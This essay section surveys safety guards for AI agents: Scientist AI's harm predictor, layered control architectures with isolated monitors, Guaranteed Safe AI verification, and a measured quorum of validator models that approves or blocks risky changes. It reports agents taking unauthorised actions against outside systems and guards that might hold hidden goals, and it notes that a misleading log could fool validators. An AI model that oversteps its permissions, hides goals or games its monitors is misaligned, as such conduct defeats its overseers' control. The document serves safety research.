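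The test assumes that withholding the action is the cautious choice. If the full disk is about to stop a hospital's booking system, blocking the deletion could do more harm than allowing it. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a conservative default action for such situations, but they don't specify one. It would probably have to differ by task.

### Why the predictor itself might be safe

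A guard that predicts harm must understand deception and manipulation, so its designers need a reason to believe it won't use them. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on how they would prepare the training data. For example, a company's statement that its product is safe would enter the data as "the company stated this", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether it was true. They also rule out any training signal that depends on what happens after people use a prediction.

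Their main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level even with the guard in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

When possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

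Nobody can calculate either number directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R is too large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way. In their example, a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guard misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If the guard had an independent 1% chance of misjudging each message, the chance of it making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

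They call this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. That would be a poor assumption here, as it is for programs written by separate teams. A single mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of reassurance is harmless, could produce thousands of the errors at once. The safety argument addresses the danger that the guard develops hidden goals, and it excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A company whose agent deletes folders has at least as much reason to worry about those mistakes.

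### The wider architecture, and which parts exist

During 2026, agents under test at AI laboratories took actions against outside systems that nobody had authorised, and Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, cite these incidents as a reason for several layers of control. Their architecture surrounds an agent with these components:

- **Context assembly** gathers the agent's goals and limits, and information about its surroundings.
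- **The scaffold** makes plans and proposes actions.
- **Supervisory models**, such as Scientist AI's predictor, forecast the consequences of each important action.
- **Independent verifiers and ordinary software checks** confirm that the action is authorised and has the right target.
- **The harness** controls the agent's tools, permissions and network connections, and has the final decision.

If the agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The harness can then allow the installation, add restrictions, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. The harness therefore has more options than a Simplex switch, which can only pass a command or replace it.

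A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to a person or an outside control system. The monitor can't change the agent's inputs or write to storage that the agent can use. It is isolated in much the same sense as an aircraft's computers are.

Permission controls, activity logs and software that lets a model use tools are already in ordinary use. The predictor is much less advanced. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the step that separates claims from facts in the training data, but they have no finished algorithm and leave tests to future work. Lu and Bengio report no implementation or trial of the combined architecture. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models as guards until a full Scientist AI exists, though they admit these guards would not be perfectly reliable. Such models could also have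 hidden goals, which is the concern that led them to propose Scientist AI.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask for stronger evidence than a guard's own estimate. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence. They argue that the developers of a highly capable AI should provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

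For the vehicle approaching a wall, the world model is the equation for stopping distance, the specification is that the gap must never fall below zero, and the proof is the argument that the vehicle never leaves its safe set. As in run-time assurance, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built. But for the agent deleting a folder, the world model would have to include every program and person that depends on the files and every law that requires keeping them, and the specification would have to define what it means to need a file.

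One objection is that this moves the hard part of the problem into the model and the specification. A verifier could check a proof perfectly and still approve a disastrous deletion if the model left out the payroll. Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

The model can include its own uncertainty. If its probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a sound way to report a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 100,000 steps, and someone would have to justify that figure too.

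They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument has some force against fears of an AI that outwits everyone. But an agent can delete a backup by mistake without predicting anything accurately, and a verifier can't use a model buried inside a neural network, because it needs one that people can inspect.

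Their best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A reviewer can challenge a written assumption that nobody will need the folder, but might not notice the same assumption inside a neural network. This is a good reason to write models, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. With a wider set, the system may do less, as when engineers allow for a wider range of road surfaces.

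Specifications become harder to write as an AI's work becomes more open-ended. Engineers routinely write them for narrow jobs, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. But whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person who follows it. A specification could forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

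### Why the aircraft guarantee does not carry over

The F-16's collision avoidance system can predict the aircraft's path because its motion follows known physical laws. No agreed equation predicts what will happen after a software agent sends an email or changes a firewall rule, because the result depends on other programs, many of them undocumented, and on how people react.

Without such an equation, engineers can't calculate a safe set. They would also need to choose the quantities that describe the system's state, which for an aircraft include height, speed and attitude. Nobody has an equivalent list for a company's computers and the people who use them.

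Software also lacks a general backup controller. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable. Restoring an earlier copy brings back deleted files, but it can't undo a sent email, a payment or a password leak. Designers can create a backup for some actions. If the system keeps every deleted folder for 30 days, restoring a folder is a fairly dependable way to recover from a bad deletion, provided someone discovers the mistake in time and the agent can't erase the stored folders.

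Engineers can test changes to a telephone network on a "digital twin", a simulated copy kept up to date with data from the real network. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, point out that the twin can predict what an action will do, but the prediction doesn't establish whether the action should be allowed in current conditions. In an F-16 that decision is easy, since the aircraft must not hit the ground. In a network, one controller may have good reason to increase capacity while another has good reason to save energy, and together they may make the service worse. Belter and Głąbowski conclude that run-time assurance must be extended before it can cover many controllers that share a changing system.

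The guard and the agent may also share blind spots if both are language models trained on much the same text. Scientist AI would learn from its data differently, which might make it less likely to share some of the agent's errors. Bengio and colleagues say it could use the same architectures and data as standard language models. That would help it match their abilities, but training it differently could not supply facts missing from the shared data.

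### Measuring a quorum of models

Engineers can still measure how often a guard is wrong on a defined set of tasks. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, did this for agents that manage cloud computers. In their example, an agent tries to delete a folder named "active" because it thinks the folder contains backups still being made. The folder actually holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission and the command is valid, so ordinary access controls allow the deletion.

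In one design, a panel of AI validators must approve each change. The panel has two, four or seven members, depending on how much damage the change could do. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The system weights their votes by their past reliability, and some roles have a veto. Only a gate separate from the agent and the validators can make the change, and it first checks the validators' signed votes.

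A trusted component also collects data about the system directly and gives it to the validators, whereas the top layer of the ACE framework depends on reports from the layers below. But the validators still read the agent's own evidence, so a misleading log entry could deceive both them and the agent.

He and Yu wrote 500 synthetic scenarios and used 100 of them to calibrate the system. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes among the rest, each run five times:

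| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse panel approved about two of the 600 unsafe trials. Asking one model several times was not clearly better than letting the agent check itself, as one would expect if copies of a model make the same mistakes. Diversity may not explain all of the improvement, because the one-model panel used only a small, fast model, while the diverse panel could also draw on two larger ones. The roles also mattered, since the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes when it used generic roles.

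He and Yu then simulated validators whose errors coincided more often. The diverse panel approved 0.8% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at full correlation. If one in every 100 changes an agent proposed were unsafe, the panel would approve about three unsafe changes per 100,000 proposals at the measured rate of 0.3%, and 84 at full correlation. At its measured rate of false rejections, the panel would also reject about 3,000 safe changes, each of which would need another attempt or a person's attention.

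The median decision took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, which is acceptable for most database changes but far too slow for an aircraft about to hit the ground. He and Yu can show that a correctly built gate makes no change without valid votes, but they do not guarantee that the votes are right. They also warn that operators must measure the error rates again when the models, instructions or work change.

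The scenarios came from templates, and rules written by He and Yu labelled each one safe or unsafe, so the results provide little evidence about hazards that nobody thought to include. The main results also leave out the ambiguous scenarios, in which information was missing and a cautious validator should have refused or asked for more information. An agent managing real systems will probably meet many cases like these.
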